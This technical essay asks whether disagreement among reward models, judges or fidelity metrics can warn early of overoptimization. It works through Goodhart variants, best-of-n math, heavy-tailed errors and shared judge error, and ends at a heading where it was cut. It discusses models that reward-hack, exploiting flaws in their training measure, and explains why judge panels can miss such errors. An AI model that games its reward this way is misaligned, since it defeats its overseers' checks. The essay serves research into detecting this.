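# Disagreement between fidelity metrics as an early sign of optimization pressure

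## What metric disagreement is and what a reliable warning would require

Metric disagreement occurs when several measures of one quality stop scoring or ranking a system's outputs alike. *Perceptual Quality Loss or Loss of Perceptual Quality?* (de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues, 2026) compares three versions of a speech-denoising model trained with increasing weight on PESQ, an algorithm that predicts how listeners would rate a recording from 1 to 5. From the version trained without PESQ to the one trained with the most weight on it, the average PESQ score rose from 2.91 to 3.73, but the waveform's signal-to-distortion ratio fell from 19.4 to 7.7 decibels. Listeners liked the version trained without PESQ best.

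The target is the quality that people want, in this case how good a listener finds the recording. A measure is any computable score meant to track the target. Fidelity metrics, such as PESQ and the signal-to-distortion ratio, measure closeness to a reference or to real data. The training measure is the one being optimized (PESQ, above), and a held-out measure is a measure of the same target that the optimizer does not use. Optimization pressure is how strongly training or selection favours outputs that score high on the training measure. Overoptimization is the stage at which the training measure still rises while the target falls.

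Developers need indirect signs because checking the target constantly is slow and expensive. Listening tests, for example, need human listeners. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a large scoring model, the "gold" model, because collecting enough human preferences cost too much. Computable measures are faster and less expensive. If they reliably began to disagree before the target fell, a developer could stop optimizing in time.

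### Goodhart's law

The idea that pressure spoils a measure comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to base policy on monetary aggregates, which measure the money in an economy, and each country tended to pick the aggregate that had moved most steadily with nominal incomes. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted by a blog on central banking, the British economist Charles Goodhart recalls telling a 1975 conference in Sydney that an observed pattern in the data "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". Goodhart meant it as a throwaway line, based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The paper is easiest to find in a reprint, Goodhart (1984), *Problems of Monetary Management*, which describes Britain's experience with its new monetary system after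 1971 as troublesome and at times unhappy.

The oil shock and the jump in inflation of 1973–74 would have disturbed monetary relationships anyway, so a breakdown alone proved little. But Goodhart found it remarkable that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the aggregates that central banks had chosen to control. This bears directly on metric disagreement because the other aggregates served, in effect, as held-out measures.

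The popular wording came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. In *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, she wrote that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Her "target" is the number people try to hit, so it corresponds to the training measure, not to the quality people want. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, state more exactly that optimization makes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy collapse. Both formulations concern only one measure and the goal it stands for. The further claim that a second measure will diverge from the first, and early enough to be useful, needs its own evidence.

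### Applying pressure and measuring it

Best-of-n sampling is a simple way to apply optimization pressure without changing the language model. The model drafts n answers to a prompt, the training measure scores them, and the user receives only the highest-scoring answer. There is no pressure when n = 1, and the pressure increases with n.

In reinforcement learning, the model produces answers, the training measure scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, typically over thousands of steps. Developers often subtract a penalty from the score for how far the model has moved from its starting version. If that penalty is small, the optimization pressure can still be strong.

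The usual measure of that movement is the KL (Kullback–Leibler) divergence. It is the average, over outputs that the optimized model produces, of the logarithm of the ratio between each output's probability after optimization and its probability before, and it is zero when optimization has not changed the probabilities.

For best-of-n one can work out the value on paper. Give every answer its percentile under the training measure, from 0 to 1. A single draw from the starting model is equally likely to land anywhere in that range. The highest of n draws lands below a percentile t with probability tⁿ, so its density at t is n·tⁿ⁻¹ times that of a single draw. The KL divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, log n + (n − 1)·log t, and since log t averages −1/n for the winning draw, the result is

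KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

This gives about 1.8 for n = 16, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000, the largest n Gao and colleagues tried. They treated the formula as exact, as did many others. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (2024) that it is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. Even if selection always returns the better one, the KL divergence is only log 2, about 0.69, whereas the formula grows without limit as n increases. The error is at most 2n(n − 1) times the probability of the most likely output, so the formula is usually close for long texts, where any particular answer is very improbable.

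KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing optimization methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning produced far more of it than best-of-n for the same improvement. Some changes to a model raise the KL divergence without affecting any score, and a small, well-aimed change can alter behaviour a great deal. A developer who finds the KL divergence at which problems begin under best-of-n therefore can't assume the same threshold applies to reinforcement learning.

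### Reward models and their arbitrary offsets

When developers optimize language models, the training measure is often a reward model, which learns to score outputs from human preferences. Annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952, the probability that they prefer answer A to answer B is

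P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

and r is the reward model's score. A lead of two points, for example, corresponds to a preference probability of 88%. Training adjusts the scores until the annotators' recorded choices become as probable as possible.

Only score differences between answers to the same prompt enter the formula. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that adding a constant to all the scores for a prompt, even a different constant for each prompt, doesn't change how well the reward model fits the data. Suppose one reward model scores two answers 1 and 3, and another scores them 11 and 13. The models agree perfectly about how the answers compare, but subtracting one set of scores from the other gives a difference of ten points that has nothing to do with quality.

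Scores therefore need a common scale before they are compared. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small term to the training objective that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero. Gao and colleagues shifted every reward model so that the starting model's answers averaged zero, and rescaled the proxy models' scores against a validation set. But a single shift for each reward model leaves the offsets of individual prompts in place. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) shows that these offsets inflate the measured disagreement among judges (language models that grade outputs) even when the judges' scores have the same overall mean and scale. One remedy is to subtract the score that each reward model gives to a fixed reference answer to the same prompt, which cancels the offset. The scales must also match, because if one reward model's scores are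 spread twice as widely as another's, a gap opens as soon as both rise, even if nothing is wrong.

### Gap, spread and rank correlation

People use the word "disagreement" for at least three statistics, and the three can move independently.

The gap is the training measure minus a held-out measure. Using it as a warning requires a training measure that can be read off, both scores on a common scale, and a value of the gap from before optimization for comparison. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, train on preference pairs without a separate reward model, so they have no obvious training measure to use. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that these methods still degrade at high KL divergence, in a similar way to methods that use a separate reward model.

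The spread is the variance among several measures' scores for the same output. For J measures with scores r₁ to r_J and mean score R, it is the average of (rⱼ − R)². Computing it requires only one output and does not depend on which measure the optimizer uses. The scores must again be on a common scale. The spread does not reveal an error that all the measures share.

Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, compares the order in which two measures place a set of outputs. It runs from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. The measures don't need a common scale, but there must be several outputs to rank, and they should answer the same prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues sampled five answers to each prompt to compute it. Pooling different prompts can hide disagreement, because two judges may agree that answers to one prompt are better than answers to another and still differ about which answer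 to pick for each prompt. Afrin and Shihab cite an audit of 5,000 prompts in which the correlation over all prompts badly overstated how useful a judge was for choosing among four answers to one prompt.

The statistics can indicate very different levels of disagreement for the same scores. Suppose the training measure scores three answers 4, 5 and 6, and a held-out measure scores them 1, 2 and 3. The gap is 3 and the spread is 2.25 for every answer, but the rank correlation is 1. If the training measure instead scores them 1, 2 and 3 and the held-out measure scores them 3, 2 and 1, the average gap is zero but the rank correlation is −1.

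*Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of a language model trained on legal questions, shows something similar in practice. It plots both the gap and the Pearson correlation (which uses the scores themselves instead of their order) between the training measure and the true score. The gap trended upward during training, so someone watching only the gap would have seen a slow deterioration. The correlation hovered near zero and often dipped below it, so someone watching only that would have seen little connection between the two scores and no clear moment to intervene.

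### Pressure or overoptimization

A widening gap may show that an optimizer has been putting pressure on the training measure, but saying that the target has begun to fall is a much stronger claim. If the training measure rises by 1.0 and the target by 0.6, the gap widens by 0.4 while the output is still getting better. Stopping at that point would forgo further improvement in the target.

In a 2022 experiment described by Eisenstein and colleagues, Bai and colleagues trained two reward models on separate portions of the same preference data. They used one to train a model with reinforcement learning and held out the other to measure the result. Both scores rose, but a gap opened between them as the model moved away from its starting point. A warning triggered by that gap would have come while the held-out score was still improving. The rising held-out score doesn't prove that the target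 was improving too, since both reward models rested on the same pretraining data and may have shared some errors.

*CriticHack* (2026), a study of visual rewards for training robots, describes overoptimization as a decline in "a gold or held-out metric" under continued optimization of the proxy. That shorthand is sensible for many purposes, but it doesn't work for judging a warning, because if any fall in a held-out measure counts as overoptimization, the measure can never give a false alarm. The harm has to be defined as a fall in the target, and the evidence for it has to come from human ratings, verified answers or, in a synthetic experiment, the gold model, rather than from the measures under test.

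Even the weaker claim, that disagreement shows pressure, requires a baseline. Imperfect metrics disagree somewhat even about outputs that nobody has optimized, so only an increase over that level can point to pressure. New prompts or a badly matched scale can also cause an increase.

### What counts as reliable and early

A warning is a rule that consists of a statistic of disagreement and a threshold that someone sets before seeing the outcome. The rule has four possible results when applied to a training run.

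| | Target falls | Target holds or rises |
|---|---|---|
| **Alarm** | correct warning, if it comes in time | false alarm |
| **No alarm** | missed case | correct silence |

A reliable rule has few misses and few false alarms. Both need to be counted, because a rule could avoid every miss by always sounding the alarm, or every false alarm by never sounding it. The share of alarms that are correct also depends on how common overoptimization is. If 10 of 100 runs overoptimize, and a rule catches 9 of them but also fires on 18 of the 90 healthy runs, it detects 90% of the overoptimized runs, but only one in three of its alarms is correct. In many experiments, researchers push every run until the target falls. These experiments can measure how often a rule misses overoptimization, but not how often it raises false alarms, because they include no healthy runs.

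An early rule fires before the target falls, with enough time left to act. The natural measure is lead time, the number of training steps between the alarm and the start of the harm. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports one for reward hacking, in which a model earns a high training score by exploiting flaws in the measure. A warning score that the researchers obtained by probing the model directly crossed its threshold of 0.35 near step 124, and sustained hacking began near step 164. The lead of 40 steps looks useful, with two reservations. It comes from trajectories averaged over several runs, so it doesn't tell us how often the order was reversed in a single run. And the study counts hacking as sustained once it reaches a quarter of outputs, so some harm had come before. (The probe is also a different kind of sign from metric disagreement, though the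 way of keeping time carries over.)

The interval between measurements also limits how short a lead can be detected. Eisenstein and colleagues computed their rank correlations every 2,000 training steps. That was enough to show a trend, but a lead of 40 steps would usually fall between two measurements and be missed.

A warning's usefulness also depends on which event it precedes. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons from reinforcement learning, reports that the number of turns a model took per task spiked about fifteen steps before its reward fell, and suggests an alarm at roughly one and a half times the normal count. This alarm warns of collapse, in which the training measure, here the reward, falls. In overoptimization the training measure keeps rising, so a sign that precedes its fall may come far too late or not at all.

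The target can begin to fall early in training. In *Better Call Reward*, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at step 15 to 44% at step 30 and 33% at step 45, less than a tenth of the way through a run of 476 steps. The training measure barely moved between the first two readings, from −0.350 to −0.342. The first drop is only five questions and could be noise, but the second makes a real decline more likely. A warning rule that required a clear rise in the training measure would have left little or no time to act.

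Thresholds may not transfer from one run to another either. *SimHack* (2026) tries to predict, before training starts, when reward hacking will set in. It tested whether models that already hack more at the outset reach that point sooner, and found that some took substantially longer than models that had hardly hacked at all. Even with the same starting model, changing the learning rate, the order of the training prompts or the number of attempts per prompt markedly changed the timing.

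## Theory: what selection on one measure does to the others

In the simplest model, the training measure M₁ and the held-out measure M₂ each equal the target G plus an error:

M₁ = G + e₁ and M₂ = G + e₂.

Best-of-n keeps the output with the highest M₁. Suppose G, e₁ and e₂ are independent standard normal variables, so that half of each measure's variance is signal and half is noise.

M₁ then has variance 2, and the highest M₁ among n outputs averages √2 times the expected maximum of n standard normal draws. That maximum grows slowly with n, and *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), a paper on reward hacking in best-of-n, uses the classical upper bound of √(2 log n). G and e₁ have the same distribution and are added with equal weight, so on average each contributes half of the selected output's M₁. The selection didn't depend on e₂, which still averages zero, so the selected output's expected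 M₂ equals its expected G.

| n | M₁ | G | M₂ | Gap (M₁ − M₂) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.09 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 2.29 | 2.29 |

The gap appears as soon as there is any selection, and it keeps growing even though the target improves throughout. A developer who stopped when the gap reached 1 would stop at n = 8 and miss more than half of the improvement available at n = 1,000. The gap here is the error that selection has picked up along with the quality. With other variances, the expected target is Var(G)/(Var(G) + Var(e₁)) times the winner's M₁, so a wide gap can result from strong pressure on a good measure or light pressure on a poor one.

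*Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) traces the name "optimizer's curse" for this effect to Smith and Winkler (2006). It derives the bias from Jensen's inequality, which here means that the average of a maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. Manheim and Garrabrant call the effect regressional Goodhart and consider it unavoidable for any inexact measure.

They distinguish three other variants. In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches unusual cases where the old relationship between measure and target no longer holds, as with a wind gauge in winds beyond its design limits. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the measure without changing what it stood for, like a teacher who raises grades without improving what students have learned. In adversarial Goodhart, other agents exploit the measure for their own goals. A held-out measure is most reliable against the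 regressional variant. It helps against the extremal variant only if its own relationship to the target also holds in the unusual cases, which a developer can't check on ordinary outputs.

### When the held-out measure follows the target

The equality of M₂ and G in the table requires only that e₂ averages zero whatever the values of G and e₁, a condition called mean-independence. The values of G and e₁ across all n outputs determine which output is selected, so the selected output's e₂ still averages zero and its expected M₂ equals its expected G. This holds at every n and without normal distributions, even if e₁ is biased, prone to extreme values or dependent on G.

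The result also holds for an idealized form of reinforcement learning. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each output's original probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score, a known result restated in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025). That factor depends only on M₁, so e₂ still averages zero. Real training only approximates this policy. A network may come to favour some outputs over others with the same M₁, and e₂ is then no longer guaranteed to average zero.

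Statisticians use the same idea to estimate the value of a winner. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a study of randomized experiments, describes sample splitting, in which half of the data is used to pick the best option and the other half to measure it. This removes the bias but widens the confidence interval. Van Hasselt's double estimator (2010), explained in *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022), works the same way. For best-of-n with a judge whose scores vary between gradings, Shah and Li (2026) note in *Holdout Best-of-N* that one fresh score of the winner is enough for an unbiased evaluation. That score estimates the judge's own average, so it corrects for the luck of a single grading but not for any systematic bias.

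The useful sign is therefore the point where M₂ starts to fall, not the size of the gap. Under these assumptions it is reliable but not early, because M₂ starts to fall at the same time as the target. Noise delays detection further. At n = 100 in the model above, a single winner's M₂ has a standard deviation of about 1.26, so if the target later fell by 0.1, a developer would need roughly 1,300 outputs from each stage for the fall to reach two standard errors. The first losses are also the hardest to detect, because a smooth curve is nearly flat around its peak.

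The slope of M₂ against M₁ may give some warning before M₂ falls. On a smooth curve, the rise in M₂ for each extra point of M₁ must shrink towards zero before M₂ can fall. In the normal model the slope stays at 0.5, so a drop below its initial value means that something has changed. The drop doesn't necessarily mean that harm is coming, because the target may level off and stay there.

### Error that both measures share

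So far e₁ and e₂ have been independent. Suppose instead that each error is the sum of a shared part, identical in both measures, and a separate part, each with variance 0.5. At n = 100 the winner's M₁ is still 3.55 and its target value is still 1.77, because neither M₁ nor its relationship to G has changed. But half of the 1.77 points of error in M₁ now also appears in M₂, which raises M₂ to 2.66 and halves the gap between M₁ and M₂ to 0.89.

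The output is exactly as good as before, but the measures agree more closely and the held-out score overstates the output's quality by half. If the measures shared all their error, the gap between them would be zero under any amount of optimization pressure.

*The Noise Is the Signal* (2026) estimates the size of this effect using an archive of experiments on customers. Each of 69 candidate proxy metrics serves as the training measure, and the "north star", the outcome that people ultimately care about, is estimated from the same customers' data. The calculation keeps the archive's error correlations, sets every true effect to zero and selects changes whose proxy result is statistically significant. The north-star estimate still shows an average gain for all 69 metrics, with a median of 0.83 standard errors, because chance variation among the same customers raises both estimates together.

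Fresh data doesn't always separate the errors either. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs an estimator so stable that fitting it again on another part of the data reliably reproduces the first fit's optimistic bias.

### How a target comes to turn

The target never falls in the normal model, because G rises by a fixed share of every increase in M₁. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) shows one way it can fall. In its model, each answer to a problem is either correct or incorrect, and the reward model's scores are normally distributed within each group, with mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c for correct answers and mean μ_w and standard deviation σ_w for incorrect ones.

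With two drafts, selection helps if a correct answer outscores an incorrect one more than half the time, which requires μ_c > μ_w. With many drafts only the extreme scores matter, and those come mostly from the group whose scores vary more. If correct answers score higher on average but incorrect answers vary more, accuracy therefore rises at first and later falls. The best scores of the two groups draw level at roughly

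n* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

This crossover gives the approximate scale of the turn, not the exact peak. With means one point apart, n* is about 7 if the standard deviations differ by 0.5, but about 3,000 if they differ by 0.25. A modest error in estimating the spread would therefore make the predicted turn far too early or too late.

Yano and colleagues estimate n* without a second measure and without knowing which answers are correct. They fit two overlapping normal distributions to the reward model's scores and assume the one with the higher mean represents the correct answers. But on problems where the reward model scores wrong answers higher on average, which is where a developer would most want the method to work, it fails because it labels the wrong answers as correct.

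A target that starts to fall as selection increases may later recover. Khalaf and colleagues call the point where overoptimization begins the "hacking threshold". Their theorem states that under best-of-n, the average of any bounded, non-negative target either moves in one direction as n grows or reverses exactly once. That is too strong, because some targets reverse twice. One such target is worth 1 for outputs between the 60th and 90th percentiles of the training measure and for those above the 99.9th, and 0 for all others. Its average is 0.30 at n = 1, 0.53 at n = 4, 0.05 at n = 45 and 0.63 at n = 1,000. A developer who stopped at the first fall would miss the recovery, though few would continue after losing 90% of the target's value.

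### Why rare, large errors matter

The effect of strong selection depends on the tail of the error, or how quickly large errors become rare. The table compares a good output (G = 1) with a poor one (G = 0). An output clears a threshold m on the training measure if its error exceeds m − G, so the good output needs one point less error to clear it. The table gives the good output's chance of clearing the threshold divided by the poor output's chance.

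| Distribution of the error | m = 2 | m = 4 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, standard deviation 1 | 7.0 | 43 | about 15,000 |
| Exponential, mean 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| Power law, P(error > x) = x^(−2.5) for x ≥ 1 | 5.7 | 2.1 | 1.3 |

With normal errors, an extra point of real quality multiplies an output's chance of passing the threshold by a factor that grows as the threshold rises, while with exponential errors the factor is constant. With power-law errors it falls towards 1, because an output that needs an error of 10 to pass has almost as good a chance as one that needs an error of 9. A very high threshold therefore selects outputs almost regardless of quality when errors follow a power law.

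*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) bases its two forms of the law on this difference. In weak Goodhart, the correlation between measure and target among only the top-scoring outputs falls to zero and further optimization is useless, while in strong Goodhart it becomes negative and further optimization does harm. When the target is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, exponential errors produce the weak form, and the expected target rises to a plateau. With the same target, power-law errors produce the strong form, and the expected target rises, then falls sharply and ends at the average of unselected outputs. When target and error are both normally distributed, the correlation declines extremely slowly while the expected target continues to rise.

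A high correlation before selection doesn't show which form applies. Their rule of thumb for thick-tailed errors is to keep at least the top 14% at a correlation of 0.99, which is about as selective as best-of-7. For normal errors at the same correlation, their formula gives a limit of about one output in 50 billion. The target's tail also matters. If it is thicker than the error's, the measure stays excellent even at the extreme. In one of their examples, both follow power laws and the error has the thicker tail, but harm begins only when selection keeps about one output in four million.

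M₁ increases more than M₂ in all these settings, so a growing gap does not help distinguish them. The trend in M₂ does help if M₂ is held out and its error is mean-independent, because its average then rises, levels off or falls with the target. But if e₂ also has a thick tail, a few extreme scores can dominate the average of M₂, and a reliable estimate requires far more outputs.

### What a KL penalty doesn't prevent

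*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a penalty on KL divergence does not necessarily keep a model away from such extremes. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its extreme values become rare more slowly than under any exponential distribution. If the starting model's scores are heavy-tailed, then for any average score and any KL limit above zero, some policy achieves that score while keeping its KL divergence from the starting model within the limit.

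For example, suppose one output in a million from the starting model scores 1,000 or more, and ordinary outputs score around 0. A new policy produces the extreme outputs 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by about 10 or more, but its KL divergence from the starting model is only 0.08, less than half the 0.19 that the usual formula gives for best-of-2. If the extreme scores come from errors, the target has not improved. "Catastrophic" in this theorem means no better than the starting model, which may still perform acceptably.

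A rule triggered by a fall in M₂ would miss this case. With mean-independent error, average M₂ does not change, and the KL divergence does not indicate a problem either. Even if the extreme outputs were five points worse than the rest, the average target would fall by only 0.05. The problem is visible in individual outputs, where one in a hundred has a gap of about 1,000. A developer should therefore look at the largest disagreements as well as the averages.

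Kwa and colleagues don't expect ordinary training to find such a policy. They think the score and the KL divergence are more likely to both grow large. They also looked for heavy tails in the scores of open reward models and found little sign of them. When the reward model Starling 7B-alpha scored 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat, the scores looked roughly normal. They then searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. A policy that 1% of the time used the highest-scoring sequence they found would have had a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average score by less than 0.03.

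A further theorem in the paper shows that if the errors have light tails and are independent of the target, weakening the penalty improves an unbounded target without limit. However, Gao and colleagues had found that models overoptimized against small reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the likely explanation is that the errors are not independent of the target.

### When the error depends on the target

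Dependence alone is not enough to cause a turn. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, let G and e₁ follow a joint normal distribution with variances a and b and covariance c. Among outputs whose M₁ exceeds a high threshold m, the expected target is approximately

m × (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

As long as the target varies more than the error, the factor is positive and the target rises without limit. But the correlation between M₁ and G among the selected outputs falls to zero. The paper calls this benign Goodhart. Among outputs that all have very high M₁, differences in M₁ are small and are a poor guide to quality, so M₁ and M₂ will rank them almost independently. An alarm based on the rank correlation between M₁ and M₂ would be false, because the selected outputs are still improving as a group.

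In the paper's other, far less benign example, the target is never negative and averages 1, and large errors occur almost only when the target is close to 0. The expected target among outputs scoring above m shrinks like 1/m^(b−1), where b now sets how fast the tail of the error falls off. With the smallest possible error set to 1, the expected target at m = 10 is about 0.01 for b = 3 and 0.001 for b = 4. The lighter tail does more harm because large errors are rarer under it and require even worse outputs.

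Here the target falls to its lowest possible value, whereas with thick-tailed independent errors it fell back only to its starting average. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the expected target can even fall without limit under strong enough selection. They construct an error that averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the target, but whose tail is thickest for the worst outputs.

Even normal errors can produce a turn if their size depends on the target. Kwa and colleagues suggest a standard normal target and a measure that is exact except for middling outputs, those with a target between −1 and 1, which receive a normal error with standard deviation 2. The measure is unbiased at every level of quality. As the threshold rises, the average target of the outputs above it climbs to about 0.74 and then drops to about 0.31, because most very high scores now belong to middling outputs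 with lucky errors. After that it creeps up again towards 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but its point survives: the target stops improving, although the error is unbiased and has a light tail.)

In each of these examples M₂ would still follow the target, since the equality allows e₁ to depend on G in any way. But it requires that the average e₂ not change with G or e₁. That is a demanding condition if the outputs that cause errors in one measure tend to cause errors in the other.

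### The geometry of reinforcement learning

*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) explains the turn without relying on random errors. It studies small decision problems with a finite number of states and actions. Each policy can be represented by a list of how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps given less weight. The numbers in this list are the coordinates of a point, and the points for all possible policies fill a solid with flat faces. A policy's expected reward is a linear function of its point, so each reward function corresponds to a direction, and optimizing it means moving as far as possible in that direction within the solid.

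Inside the solid, training moves in a straight line in the direction of the training reward. If the true reward's direction is less than 90° away, both rewards increase. The path eventually reaches a face, where the probability of some action is zero and can't go lower. It then follows the face in whatever direction still raises the training reward fastest, which may lower the true reward. Each further face changes the path's direction again, and the true reward may start to fall at any of these changes.

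Suppose the training reward and the true reward increase in directions 60° apart in a two-dimensional space. Before the path reaches the wall, each unit of movement raises the training reward by 1 and the true reward by 0.5. If the wall then deflects the path by 45°, away from the true reward's direction, each further unit still raises the training reward by 0.71 but lowers the true reward by 0.26.

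A held-out reward whose direction lies between the two, 40° from the training reward and 20° from the true one, gains 0.77 per unit before the wall and 0.09 after it. Because it keeps rising along this wall, a rule that waits for a fall misses the harm, even though the held-out reward is much closer to the true reward than the training reward is. The only sign is the sudden loss of slope at the wall itself. Until then, all three rewards rise in fixed proportions, so there is no earlier warning. Training methods that approach the wall gradually would make the change in slope less abrupt, which might allow a little warning.

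Karwowski and colleagues tested how often the true reward rises and then falls in grid worlds, tree-shaped environments and random environments with up to 512 states. For each environment, they drew two random reward functions, treated one as the true reward and blended the two in different proportions to make training rewards. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 data points, so an alarm that sounded every time would have been false about four times in five. The percentage reflects how they generated the rewards and isn't an estimate for real systems, but it does show that training on an imperfect reward often doesn't cause this pattern.

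They also derive a rule for stopping training, based on the gain in training reward at each step divided by the distance the policy's point has moved. Training stops when this ratio, relative to the gain from an unobstructed unit step, drops below sin θ, where θ is an upper bound on the angle between the training reward and the true reward. In the two-dimensional example, the ratio drops from 1 to 0.71 at the wall. A developer who knows that the angle is at most 60° stops there, because sin 60° is 0.87. A developer who believes it is at most 40° continues, because sin 40° is only 0.64, and the true reward then falls.

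With a valid bound, the rule prevented the fall in every experiment, but average losses of reward ranged from 10% to 44% depending on the environment. These losses occur because the rule stops as soon as any reward function within the angle could start to fall, even if the actual one would have kept rising. The rule also requires the distance between policies, which is hard to compute outside small problems.

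Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance without a mathematical description of how the measure differs from the target. They regard strong Goodhart as the plausible default under heavy optimization. The roughly normal scores of the reward models above and the 19.3% in small environments count somewhat against that default, though neither result comes from a powerful general system. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a capable enough agent that maximizes a proxy causes catastrophe unless the proxy carries an astronomical amount of information. It also proves that some proxies still lead to an improvement when capabilities are sufficiently limited, but that alone doesn't establish where the safe range ends.

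Disagreement between two measures can't supply the upper bound that the stopping rule needs on the training reward's error, which was 60° in the example above. It gives only a lower bound on the error of the worse measure. If the training reward and a held-out reward are 40° apart, at least one of them must be 20° or more from the true reward.

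## Theory: which errors disagreement can reveal

Measures that share an error can agree and still be wrong, and adding more judges doesn't fix this. Afrin and Shihab use the covariances among the judges' errors to work out how much of a panel's error can be detected from the spread of its scores.

Suppose J judges score an output, and each score is again the target G plus an error eⱼ. Over the starting model's outputs, each error has mean zero and variance s², and the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The developer has already put the scores on a common scale and removed the prompt offsets.

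The panel's average score contains the average error, ē. Its variance is the sum of all the variances and covariances of the errors, divided by J². There are J variances of s² each and J(J − 1) covariances that average ρs², so

Var(ē) = s²(1/J + (J − 1)ρ/J).

G cancels out of the spread, which is therefore the average of (eⱼ − ē)². This equals the average of eⱼ² minus ē², and its expected value is s² − Var(ē), which gives

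expected spread = s²(J − 1)(1 − ρ)/J.

The two quantities always add up to s². For five judges with s² = 1:

| Error correlation ρ | Error variance of the average | Expected spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.08 |

When panels have equally accurate judges, the panel whose judges disagree least therefore has the least reliable average. A developer who took low disagreement as reassurance would trust that panel most.

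Each error can be split into a shared part c and a separate part uⱼ. Averaging reduces the separate part but not the shared part, so Var(ē) = Var(c) + Var(u)/J. The expected spread is (J − 1)Var(u)/J, which doesn't depend on c. With ρ = 0.5, going from five judges to a hundred would only reduce the error variance of the average from 0.60 to 0.505.

The spread can still work as a warning, but relying on it assumes that the shared and unshared parts of the error variance grow together. If optimization leads to outputs on which s² is four times as large and ρ is still 0.5, the spread rises from 0.4 to 1.6 and the error variance of the average rises from 0.6 to 2.4. If only the shared part grows, from a variance of 0.5 to 3.5, the error variance of the average rises to 3.6 but the spread stays at 0.4.

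### Selection can leave the spread unchanged

Best-of-n can pick up a great deal of error without affecting the spread. Suppose the target and the errors are normal and independent of each other, all with variance 1, and every pair of judges has the same error correlation. A judge's deviation from the panel's average is then uncorrelated with the average, which for normal variables means independent of it. Picking the output with the highest average therefore doesn't change the expected spread, however large n is. Selecting on one judge's score and holding out the other four can change it. With five judges and n = 100, the results are:

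| | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Spread before selection | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Spread after selecting on the average | 0.80 | 0.08 |
| Average score minus target | 0.46 | 1.66 |
| Spread after selecting on one judge | 1.24 | 0.08 |
| That judge's score minus target | 1.77 | 1.77 |

With independent errors and a single training judge, the spread rises by about half, which a developer might notice. At ρ = 0.9, the spread barely changes under either method, even though the winner's score is more than 1.6 points too high.

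If the spread does rise while training optimizes the panel's average, the outputs have probably changed in a way that enlarges the judges' separate errors, for example by becoming unlike anything in the judges' training data. That change is worth knowing about, but unfamiliar outputs aren't always worse.

### Why the scores alone cannot identify shared error

Afrin and Shihab prove that no statistic computed from the judges' scores would solve the problem. Suppose each output's quality G changed by an amount h and every judge's error eⱼ on that output changed by −h, where h is positive for some outputs, negative for others, and averages zero. Each judge's score would be (G + h) + (eⱼ − h), which is still G + eⱼ. Every statistic computed from the scores would therefore stay the same, including the spread, the rank correlations and the gap between a training measure and a held-out measure,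 even though the panel's average error on each output had changed by −h.

Suppose five judges all give an essay 8 points. The essay may deserve 8, or it may deserve 3 and contain a trick that earns 5 extra points from every judge. The scores are the same in both cases, and adding more judges with the same weakness or more essays with the same trick would not show which case is true.

A developer can get past this limit only with outside information about quality or an assumption about how the errors arise. CARE, a method for combining judges, makes an assumption of this kind by modelling the scores as arising from a hidden quality and hidden influences that several judges share. Afrin and Shihab tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with checkable answers. Five judges scored 32 answers to each of 120 problems. Averaging their scores picked a correct answer for 12 problems,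 CARE did so for 11, and a rule that penalized disagreement did so for 13. A difference of one problem is too small to show that one method is better, and the test was weak because the small model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time.

### How far the winner can be overrated

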